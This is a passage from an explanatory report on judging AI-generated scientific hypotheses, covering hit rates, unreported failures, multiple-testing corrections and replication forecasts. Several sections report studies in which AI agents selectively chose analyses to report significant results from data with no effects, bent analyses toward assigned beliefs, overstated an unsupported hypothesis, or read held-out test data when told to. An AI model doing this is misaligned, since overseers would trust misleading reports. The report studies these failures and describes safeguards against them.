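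Anthropic compares its 27% hit rate with a typical rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database of protein designs. The database covers other targets and other teams, so part of the gap may reflect easier targets or more computing power. The comparison is closer for one target, RBX1, where Claude's hit rate was 40% in its best setup, against 3.7% for the entrants in an earlier public design competition. But those entrants may have had less time and computing power, and nobody tested human specialists with the same software and computing budget.

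These results support the claim that Claude can design proteins that bind their targets, but they don't show that any of these proteins blocks its target in a living cell, survives in the bloodstream or helps patients. Anthropic describes tight binding as only the first step towards a drug, and plans further measurements to confirm its hit rates.

### An audit of claims drawn from old data

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature and analyses existing datasets. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and checked how often randomly chosen genes did as well as the ones Kosmos picked. This comparison, called a null simulation, shows what results to expect when there is nothing special to find.

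The AI system Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that protects against cancer. In the four cell lines with complete data, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. About 76% of random gene sets produced a relationship at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as refuted, but "unsupported" would be fairer. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve, and this dataset could not have confirmed the hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold. Kosmos should not have presented the hypothesis as a discovery.

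The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, that would predict how strongly breast cancer cells react to radiation. When tested, 34% of random genes predicted this as well as OGT did. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. The auditors called this a clear success.

This result deserves some caution, because 0.39% of the 10,000 random genes is still 39 genes. It is much stronger evidence if Kosmos chose CDO1 from the literature before looking at the data than if it searched thousands of genes in the same dataset for a strong correlation, since such a search would almost certainly find one. An overseer would need the system's logs to know which happened. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that published work on metabolism may have guided the choice, and acknowledge that they tested the claim on the same data Kosmos had used.

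The last hypothesis was a set of 12 genes meant to predict which men's prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Among 248 patients, higher scores were associated with more than twice the rate of recurrence (p = 0.007), but 37% of random 12-gene sets gave an effect at least as large. Many genes become more active when cells divide quickly, and fast-growing tumours are more likely to return, so almost any handful of such genes has some predictive value. However, the set ranked patients by time to recurrence better than 98% of random sets did, and the auditors judged the result ambiguous.

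The audit found one hypothesis supported, one uncertain and one unsupported. It took few resources because all the data were public, and it exposed weaknesses that readers could miss in a fluent report. But it was a reproduction with extra checks and included no new experiments. It is still unknown whether CDO1 predicts anything in other cancer cells.

### True, new and important

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery by AI agents in its new life sciences laboratory. Researchers set about 950 agents to search a massive DNA database, and the agents found a set of enzymes associated with repeated stretches of DNA (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) states that the company's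 scientists gave only high-level direction and that the system's function is still unknown.

Days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the company's account, saying that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The objection is about who found the enzymes and how independently, and doesn't imply that the enzymes aren't real.

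Each side's account is possible. Both teams may have found the same enzymes separately, as often happens when many people can search the same DNA, and the overlap would then make the finding more credible. Or the agents may have drawn on the Copenhagen research in some way. In that case the discovery was not independent and the agreement adds no evidence, although the enzymes may still be exactly as described. To decide, someone would have to examine the agents' records and establish whether anything the Copenhagen team typed could have reached the agents.

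Nobody knows yet what the new system does, so the importance of its enzymes is still unclear. CRISPR became valuable because scientists worked out what it did and then how to use it. The new system's resemblance to CRISPR makes it worth studying but gives little reason to expect another gene-editing tool.

The novelty of Robin's proposal to use ripasudil for dry macular degeneration is also open to question. One paper Robin had found showed that Y-27632, a drug in the same family, helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors engulf more material, and scientists had already suggested such drugs for other retinal diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues maintain that Robin was the first to propose them for dry macular degeneration because of this effect. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew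 White, one of Robin's developers, welcomed that reaction because it meant that people found the idea believable. The developers also accepted that ripasudil was not a bold leap like those AI has made in the board game Go, and that it needed further validation.

White has a point. A hypothesis one short step from published work is less new than a surprising one, but it is also more likely to be true. Overseers should decide which of these qualities they need. A doctor treating a patient who is losing their sight has no reason to care whether a person or a machine thought of the drug first, but this matters a great deal to a funder deciding whether to pay for an AI system because it finds things that scientists miss.

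### What small numbers can show

Three successes out of five is a hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If only 15% of the system's drugs worked, it would get three or more successes out of five about 2.5% of the time. If 95% worked, it would get three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Rates between these limits are compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

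| What the laboratory or auditors tested | Successes | Hit rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| Co-Scientist, liver targets | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% |
| Specialist, liver targets | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–84% |
| GPT-4 drug pairs, first round | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5–57% |
| GPT-4 drug pairs, second round | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19–99% |
| Kosmos, audited hypotheses | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1–91% |
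| Claude, targets with a binder | 14 of 15 | 93% | 68–100% |
| Claude, individual designs | 354 of 1,320 | 27% | 24–29% |

The rows measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Claude's individual designs had the lowest hit rate of any AI system except GPT-4 in its first round, but that result is also the most precisely measured and probably the most impressive. Its narrow range applies only to the 15 targets tested. Hit rates for individual targets ran from 0% to 90%, and that spread is a better guide to what might happen with a new target.

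The ranges also depend on the tested cases being a fair sample of what the system proposes. If specialists picked the most promising ones, the range reflects their selection as well as the system's proposals, and the system's unaided hit rate may lie outside it.

A hit rate means little unless we also know how often other drugs would pass the same test, which can't be worked out from the hit rate itself. Suppose a third of all approved drugs slowed leukaemia cells at the doses the laboratory used. Someone who picked five at random would then get three or more successes about 21% of the time, so Co-Scientist's three successes would be almost no evidence of skill. If only 5% of approved drugs did so, a random choice would do as well only about once in 900 attempts, and the same result would be very strong evidence of skill.

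The missing hit rate for drugs chosen without AI would be fairly easy to measure in cell experiments. A laboratory could test equal numbers of drugs chosen by the AI system, by specialists without AI, and at random, without telling the people running the experiments how each drug was chosen. It would need about 40 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true hit rates of 60% and 30%. A fourth group, chosen by specialists from the AI system's list, would show how much of the success comes from human selection.

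### The proposals that nobody counted

Failures can disappear at several points between an AI system's output and a published success. The system discards some ideas itself, a scientist picks a few of the rest to test, some tests go wrong for practical reasons, and the researchers decide which results to write up. The missing-denominator problem is that the hit rate an overseer sees divides the successes by only the number of ideas left near the end of this process.

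Having a specialist choose which hypotheses to test can greatly change the reported success rate. If a system proposes 30 drugs, a specialist picks 5 to test, and 3 work, the reported rate is 60%. Had the laboratory tested all 30, the rate could have been as low as 10%, if all the untested drugs failed, or as high as 93%, if they all worked. The low end is more plausible if the specialist is good at choosing, but no one can calculate the rate for all 30 from the published result.

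Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin made 30 proposals in its first round and that they tested the top five in Robin's own ranking. The total number tested across both rounds is harder to establish. Their list of compounds and concentrations has 21 entries, but the two rounds of testing they describe account for about 16. The other five may have been comparisons, or the team may have prepared them and never used them, or they may have failed in an experiment that the paper leaves out. None of these would be improper, but an overseer would have to ask the team what happened to them before working out a hit rate.

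The share of test results that go unreported is probably much larger for Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind developed and tested the system with researchers from more than 100 institutions, some of whom have published or will publish successes. A laboratory that tried three of the system's ideas and got nothing has little reason to write a paper, and a journal has little reason to accept one. The known successes therefore don't show how often the system is right, because even a system that is usually wrong could produce them if enough of its ideas were tested.

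Anthropic's binder test avoids most of these problems. The company fixed the number of designs for each target, reported the total, named the target that failed and the one it excluded, and released the laboratory data. It could do so because each test was quick and standardised. To give overseers a comparable record for drug hypotheses, a developer could publish its proposals before testing begins, then report the outcome for each one, including those that no laboratory tested.

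As of December 2026, no unconnected laboratory seems to have published a repeat of the leukaemia, liver, retinal or breast cancer experiments. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience were independent of Anthropic, but they ran the first test of each design, not a repeat. Guan and colleagues tested several batches of organoids, but all within the same project, and the auditors of Kosmos re-analysed old data.

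This limits how much these successes should raise an overseer's estimate of how often AI-generated findings replicate. The simple updating method described earlier started from a 30% chance of replication and adjusted it as an AI system's findings passed or failed independent tests. If Co-Scientist's three successes out of five had been replications, the estimate would have risen to 40%. But they were first results, and human scientists' first results also look good before anyone repeats them. None of Co-Scientist's results counts as an independent test, so the estimate stays at 30%.

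## How does cheap hypothesis generation change the rate of false discoveries?

If an AI system proposes a hundred times as many hypotheses, and these are as likely to be true as before and go through the same tests, a laboratory will get a hundred times as many false positives and a hundred times as many true positives, so the share of its positive results that are false won't change. That share rises when the extra hypotheses are less likely to be true on average, when someone tries many analyses and reports only the best-looking one, or when checking can't keep up. Selective analysis is the best documented of these problems. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four current AI models datasets that contained no real effects, and the models reported significant results for 54% to 98% of the datasets.

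### More hypotheses or better ones

The table extends the earlier leukaemia calculation, again with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold.

| Drugs tested | Share that work | True positives | False positives | Positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 30% | 24 | 3.5 | 87% |

If 10% of candidate drugs are effective, testing 10,000 instead of 100 means an overseer pays to follow up far more false leads, but each positive result is as trustworthy as before.

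The quality of hypotheses will probably fall as their number grows, though. A specialist who may suggest only 100 drugs will pick the most plausible, while a system that suggests 10,000 has to include many unlikely ones. If only 1% of the 10,000 work, 86% of the positive results are false. The laboratory still finds 80 effective drugs instead of 8, so the longer list can be worth testing if someone is willing to separate the true results from the false ones. Repeating all 575 positive experiments would raise the share of true results to 72%, and repeating those that were positive again would raise it to about 98%. The shorter list needs only one round of repeats to reach 97%.

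An AI system can also improve the list of drugs to test. If 30% of its top 100 drugs work, 87% of the positive results are true, for the same number of experiments. AI can therefore raise or lower the false discovery rate, and nobody has measured the base rate of true hypotheses among AI drug proposals well enough to say which is more common.

A survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech provides some indirect evidence. According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, nearly half said that AI steered them towards incremental topics with plenty of data and clear standards of success. Fewer than three in ten had become more willing to take on risky topics. Hypotheses on safe topics are probably true more often, so choosing such topics would raise the base rate of true hypotheses, but scientists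 would find less that is new.

The survey also suggests that testing is falling behind hypothesis generation. In it, 41% of the scientists reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than three years earlier, and they most often named physical experiments and data collection as their main bottleneck. These are only impressions, and Google sells AI, but a growing backlog is not a flattering result for the company.

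A backlog does little harm as long as everyone treats the hypotheses as untested. The harm comes when people act on positive results that nobody has repeated. Suppose a laboratory can repeat 25 experiments a month. If it gets 12 or 13 positive results, it can repeat them all, and only about 3% of those that pass will be false. If it gets 1,250 positive results from equally good hypotheses and experiments, it can repeat only 2% of them. If people accept the rest without repeating them, about 36% of the accepted claims will be false.

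### Many analyses of one experiment

In these calculations each drug has one test, but most datasets allow many. A researcher analysing the twelve leukaemia cultures could choose among three days, two ways of counting cells and two statistical tests, and could keep or drop an odd-looking culture. These choices alone give 24 possible analyses, and a specialist could defend any of them.

If a drug does nothing, each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. Across 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The real figure is lower when the analyses use the same cultures, because their results tend to agree, but an agent can run hundreds of them. If an agent ran 20 independent analyses on each of 100 drugs, ten of them effective, and reported the best result for each, all ten effective drugs would come out positive. So would about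 58 of the 90 useless ones, which means only 15% of the positives would be true.

The agent can make a false discovery more likely without intending to mislead anyone, or even running more than one test. Suppose it plots the counts, sees the widest gap on day two, and compares the cultures only on that day. It reports this single test accurately, but it would have chosen day three if the gap had been wider then, so the drug had three chances to look effective. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that merely inspecting the data first can create this problem, because the agent then uses the same data to choose the test and to run it.

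### Significant results from data with no effects

To measure how often this happens, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at two points in time. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding", and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. An analyst who picked one test in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time.

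| Model | Reports that led with a significant result | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports that opened without a concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reports of significant results and 54% of Claude Opus's, the opening stated that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests. Someone who collected only the headline p-values would have missed these warnings, because no agent gave its corrected p-value there.

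A reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong with the code either. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effects, they got significant results 4–6% of the time, as they should. The analyses were sound, so the problem was how the agent had picked them.

The researchers also used real data from a trial of a workplace health programme, which is closer to biomedicine than the employment trial. They shuffled the labels showing which employees had access to the programme, so any apparent effect was due to chance. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect as its main finding in all 34 shuffled versions. The risk of a false finding is smaller in an experiment with twelve cultures, which offers fewer choices of analysis than a trial with dozens of variables, but a dataset with measurements of 20,000 genes offers far more.

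The same model can behave differently on another task, so an overseer can't assume that a model which was careful with one dataset will be careful with the next. On a dataset about minimum wages, the researchers asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". GPT-6.1-Sol was about twice as likely as usual to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the request in 97% of runs and showed no measurable selection.

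In one study, an assigned opinion seemed enough to change an AI agent's findings. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a belief, for example that coffee is good or bad for health, or that the balance of gut bacteria does or doesn't affect body weight. They then asked the agents to analyse real data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs started with nearly identical results, which drifted apart as the agents chose what to try next. The analyses they chose to report fitted their beliefs even better. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most human reviewers found none in 31 of 40 sampled reports. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

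That finding may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated one of the four questions, about immigration and support for the welfare state, and saw the same pattern with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet Luna is the model that led with a significant result in 98% of the simulated trials. An assigned opinion seems to affect newer models less than a request for something compelling does.

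Even explicitly asking an AI agent for a particular answer doesn't always change its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with instructions to select the defensible result that best matched the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significant in the requested direction rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, with overlapping margins of error. Claude Code mostly changed its conclusions, not its estimates, so an overseer would have learned more from the estimates.

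Fa and Culjak (2026) give a medical example with only two agents in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave both agents the same US health survey, and told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link. The first reported a link (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they appear to, because the first agent's effect was tiny and fell within the second agent's margin of error. The effect was 0.045 points on a depression scale from 0 to 27 for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. The second agent found "no link" partly by choosing a less precise analysis.

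### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and the chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. But the stricter threshold reduces power. With 100 drugs the threshold falls to 0.0005, and experiments that had 80% power would detect only about 25% of the effective drugs. To get back to 80%, the laboratory would need about 2.4 times as many cultures per drug, or about 3.7 times as many if it tested 10,000 drugs.

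The Bonferroni correction suits decisions in which a single false claim would do serious harm. Early in a search, an overseer can usually tolerate a few false leads if most are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed for this situation because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those accepted.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is its rank divided by ten, times 0.05.
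3. Find the last p-value on the list that is no higher than its limit.
4. Accept that result and all those above it.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No | No |
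| 8 | 0.340 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.580 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | No | No |

The largest p-value within its limit is 0.019, so the laboratory accepts four drugs, including the one at 0.017 that missed its own limit. It would have accepted six drugs without any correction and two with Bonferroni. The invented blood-pressure drug, with a p-value of 0.03, would count as significant if it were the only drug tested, but not when tested with the other nine.

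The Benjamini-Hochberg correction becomes stricter when few of the hypotheses are true. The next table shows roughly what a laboratory would find on average if its experiments had 80% power before any correction.

| Drugs tested | No correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 10 work | 8 true, 4.5 false | 2.5 true, 0.05 false | 4 true, 0.2 false |
| 10,000, of which 100 work | 80 true, 495 false | 4 true, 0.05 false | 11 true, 0.6 false |
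| 100, of which 30 work | 24 true, 3.5 false | 7.5 true, 0.04 false | 17 true, 0.6 false |

When a laboratory corrects for the number of tests, ranking hypotheses well helps it find effective drugs far more than running extra experiments does. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 100 experiments on well-ranked hypotheses yield 17 effective drugs, while 10,000 experiments on weak ones yield 11.

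### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can accept any result, but an AI system that proposes new drugs every week never has a complete set. Online error control instead evaluates each result as it arrives, drawing on a limited allowance for error. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses a version called LORD. Before each test, the laboratory uses a small part of the allowance, and that amount is the test's significance threshold. If the result passes, the allowance increases. This is possible because the target limits the share of discoveries that are false, so a 5% limit permits one false claim among 20 discoveries but not among two.

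In Sargsyan's worked example, the target is 5%, the opening budget is 0.005 and each discovery earns 0.045.

| Test | Budget before | Threshold (amount spent) | p-value | Discovery? | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00027 | 0.00009 | Yes | 0.0497 |
| 2 | 0.0497 | 0.00247 | 0.04784 | No | 0.0473 |
| 3 | 0.0473 | 0.00057 | 0.00001 | Yes | 0.0917 |
| 4 | 0.0917 | 0.00290 | 0.32467 | No | 0.0888 |
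| 5 | 0.0888 | 0.00093 | 0.13846 | No | 0.0879 |

The threshold rises sharply after a discovery and shrinks after a failure. The second p-value is below the usual 5% threshold but about twenty times the threshold used here. A laboratory whose first 99 tests all failed would face a threshold of about 0.000002 for the hundredth, so testing many poor AI proposals first could cause it to miss a good one. It should therefore test the most promising hypotheses first.

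Sargsyan proposes building this accounting into AI research software so that an agent cannot skip it. The surrounding program sets each threshold, runs the statistical test, and gives the agent only the data it needs to develop its idea. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true, the ordinary 5% threshold detected about 128 of the true ones (64%) but also produced about 90 false discoveries, which were 41% of all discoveries. With LORD, there was fewer than one false discovery (1.1% of the total), but only about 58 of the true hypotheses (29%) were detected. The target was to keep false discoveries to 5% of the total, so LORD was stricter than necessary and missed some real effects it could have detected, though less strict versions exist.

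The simulation used valid p-values generated by a computer, so it tested only the accounting. Sargsyan separately tested whether agents could get at data they weren't supposed to see. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told where the data were and instructed to load any test data it could find, it wrote code that read the file every time. When the file was absent from the environment where the code ran, every attempt failed. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file. Removing the file is clearly safer than asking an agent not to look, but the main program doesn't yet use this protection.

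### Can agents correct for their own searching?

Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and LORD all depend on an accurate record of the tests. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied often counted their own tests and corrected for them, but the counts were erratic. On random parts of the minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol's counts ranged from 6 to 194. Such counts also leave out analyses that the agent would have run if the data had looked different, like the comparison on day three in the leukaemia example.

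Their alternative is to rerun the agent from scratch on many random subsets of the data and record whether it picks the original analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable. If it is about twice as likely to do so, the p-value roughly doubles. In one run, this method raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.053, whereas GPT-6.1-Sol's correction for 26 tests had raised it to 0.70. On the simulated trials with no effects, it cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%.

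That took 640 reruns for each finding. The method also misses real effects. In another simulation, it detected an effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. It also needs a large dataset, because a tenth of a 2,000-person trial is still large enough to use, while a tenth of twelve cultures is only about one culture. For most preclinical experiments, it is simpler and more powerful to fix the analysis first and then grow new cultures.

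If a dataset is large enough to split, researchers can reserve part of it for testing instead of using the new cultures. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of the agent's whole search with a final test on data the agent has not used. In an economic forecasting example, this helped distinguish real improvements from methods that happened to fit the original sample.

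### What no correction can repair

Correcting for ten tests does little if 200 were run. If 200 useless drugs are tested, there is an 18% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.001, which looks convincing in a list of ten. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, mostly for computing research. They found that 83% released their code and about 67% disclosed how they selected results, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone retrace a run. Without a log, an overseer should treat the number of tests as unknown and rely on a new experiment rather than a statistical correction.

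The p-values also have to be valid. In one of Sargsyan's examples, an unsuitable statistical test treated 30 overlapping parts of a dataset as independent, so three proposed improvements got p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's strict thresholds. A valid test gave them p-values between 0.125 and 1. Faulty experiments can cause the same problem. If the solvent kills the cells, every drug in the screen may get a tiny p-value and pass any correction.

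Errors that affect many hypotheses at once are harder to see, because these methods control only an average. Suppose a laboratory compares 100 drugs with the same six untreated cultures, and those six happen to grow unusually well. Dozens of useless drugs could then look effective. Over many screens, the share of false claims might still average 5%, but in this screen it could be close to 100%. LORD's guarantee requires independent results, so Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own unused portion of the data, which leaves less data to test each one.

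AI systems can also share errors because they learned from the same papers. If about half of the prominent claims in cancer biology are true, as the replication evidence suggests, three unrelated claims behind a hypothesis will all be true only about one time in eight. A sound experiment would still expose most of the resulting mistakes. The greater danger is mistaking agreement for evidence. Suppose an AI system takes from a paper the false claim that leukaemia cells need a certain protein, and proposes 60 drugs that block that protein. Even if none of them works, about three will test positive by chance. Those three results would look like strong support for the original claim, especially if a second AI system that learned from the same paper rates them as plausible.

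Ding and colleagues note that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with past research and still follow a handful of templates. Many systems score ideas one at a time, so they cannot detect this repetition. An overseer could group the proposals by the published claim they depend on, and have a laboratory check that claim before paying to test 60 drugs based on it.

Synthetic data, which an AI model generates to imitate real measurements, can introduce errors into the evidence itself. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports the computational biologist Thomas Burger's view that using a model to suggest drugs is relatively low-risk, because the suggestions still have to be tested in real experiments. He considers it riskier to use a model to fill in missing measurements or create a comparison group, because scientists may mistake an artifact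 of the model for real biology. He warns that they would have trouble noticing if a signal changed during a long computation.

Synthetic data can also make a chance result look certain. A model trained on the twelve leukaemia cultures to generate data for 1,000 more will tend to copy any difference between the treated and untreated ones, even if it arose by chance. The p-value could then be close to zero although nobody had grown a new culture, and the same chance difference could distort tests of every other hypothesis on those data. An overseer should ask which values were measured and have someone repeat the analysis with those alone.

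## Can experts or AI reviewers tell in advance which hypotheses will hold?

Experts and AI reviewers can both do better than chance, but not well enough to replace an experiment. Researchers' forecasts for the Brazilian replication project agreed moderately well with the results, but cancer researchers were far too optimistic about five mouse experiments, none of which replicated. Two leading AI models rated a true biological hypothesis above a false one about three times out of four, but their probabilities were no more accurate than always answering 50%.

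Even a modest ability to rank hypotheses is valuable when a laboratory can test only a few of those it receives, because the ranking determines what share of the tested hypotheses are true.

### What a modest ranking can achieve

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 proposed drugs kill leukaemia cells. If the laboratory can test only 100 drugs and chooses them at random, it will test about 10 effective ones. A reviewer who scores all 1,000 drugs may be able to raise that number.

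The AUROC, a common measure of ranking skill, is the chance that a reviewer gave a randomly chosen effective drug a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

If a reviewer scores 75% and the ratings of effective and useless drugs form two bell curves of equal width, the average effective drug is rated 0.95 standard deviations higher than the average useless one. To select exactly 100 drugs, the laboratory sets the cut-off 1.43 standard deviations above the average useless drug. About 32 of the 100 effective drugs and 68 of the 900 useless ones are rated above the cut-off, so the base rate in the tested group is 32% instead of 10%.

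| Reviewer's AUROC | Effective drugs among the top 100 | Positive results that are true after one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 64% |
| 60% | 17 | 77% |
| 75% | 32 | 88% |
| 82% | 41 | 92% |

The last column uses the same 80% power and 5% threshold as before. A reviewer who is right only 60% of the time cuts the share of false positives from 36% to 23% without any extra experiments.

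But with the 75% reviewer, the laboratory never tests the other 68 effective drugs. Ranking also doesn't help enough when very few of the drugs work. If only 100 of 10,000 work, the same reviewer's top 1,000 will contain about 37 of them, and after one experiment only 38% of the positive results will be true. That percentage would be higher for an unranked list in which 10% of the drugs work.

### Researchers' forecasts of replications

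Before the Brazilian replications began, 70 researchers estimated how likely individual experiments were to replicate. Each chose one laboratory method and read summaries of 20 experiments that used it, including the original results and statistics. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the evidence the replications later produced, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The researchers had been trying to predict whether the combined replications would be significant in the original direction, and the correlation with that outcome was 0.44.

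Only nine of the 45 experiments met that standard. At that success rate, a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 80%. A predictor that accurate would be very useful, but nine successes are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely. The project's coordinators also tested many other possible predictors of replication, and warn that such correlations could have arisen by chance.

These researchers had an easier task than someone ranking untested hypotheses, because they could see the original effect size, the p-value and how much the measurements varied. A reviewer with a list of 1,000 untested drugs has none of this information.

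The forecasts for the cancer replication project were much less accurate. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 experts about the project's first six mouse experiments. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would be statistically significant and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original. When the survey was published, five of the replications had results, and none had found a statistically significant effect or one as large as the original.

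The survey used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.40 overall and 0.55 on statistical significance, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

Knowing more about the topic didn't help. Experts were slightly less accurate about experiments in their own area than about others, although this difference could be due to chance. More confident experts were also less accurate. Scientists with more highly cited papers did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

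Five failures can show that the forecasts were too high, but without any successes to compare them with, we can't tell whether the experts could identify which experiments would replicate. An average forecast of 75% would also have been far too high for the animal experiments as a whole, since only 12% of positive effects in animals were significant when repeated in the finished project.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a study will replicate, have a similar weakness. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market forecasts with the outcomes of 70 replications. The forecasts separated stronger studies from weaker ones well, but were too optimistic overall. Markets also aren't always more accurate than surveys. Benjamin and colleagues mention that a market outperformed a survey of psychologists, but that a survey of economists outperformed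 a market. About 57 of the Brazilian forecasters also traded in a market, but the coordinators left those results for a later paper.

An overseer can partly correct for this optimism by using expert ratings only to rank the findings, and past replication rates to estimate their average chance of replicating. If specialists rate ten findings' chances between 60% and 90%, the one rated 90% is probably the most likely to replicate, but its actual chance may still be below half.

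### Language models and experimental results

It is harder to test an AI model's ability to predict results than a person's, because the results may be in the model's training data. The cancer project's results have been public for years, so a current model that "predicted" them might be reproducing them from that data. A fair test needs results that are unpublished or that became public after the model's training data ended.

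Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, took the first approach. They wrote 405 questions about experiments in papers published after March 2025, half of them in biology, and turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the papers. Each question described an experiment and asked for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. These precautions work only for models whose training data ended before the papers came out. Newer models may have been trained on them, so the questions will become less useful over time.

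The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, answering questions in their own specialities, got about 20% right. A number or an explanation is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no answer, so these scores don't imply that either group did worse than guessing, and they can't be compared directly with an AUROC.

The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when they could make a good prediction. When they rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, they were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every confidence level, but it was higher on questions the experts considered predictable. A specialist could therefore first judge whether a result is predictable, and an overseer could ignore the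 AI forecast if it isn't.

The newest models in that test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well behind the best. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested two later ones, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their questions covered three kinds of hypothesis:

- a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
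- a line of cancer cells depends on a particular gene
- a genetic variant is linked to a human trait

For each question, the model read up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers already knew the answer from a large public dataset. They chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses were true.

The AUROC was 74% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 75% for Claude Opus 5, which is the level in the worked example above. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The models ranked the hypotheses usefully, but their probabilities were generally too low. They also changed their probabilities by more than each new result justified.

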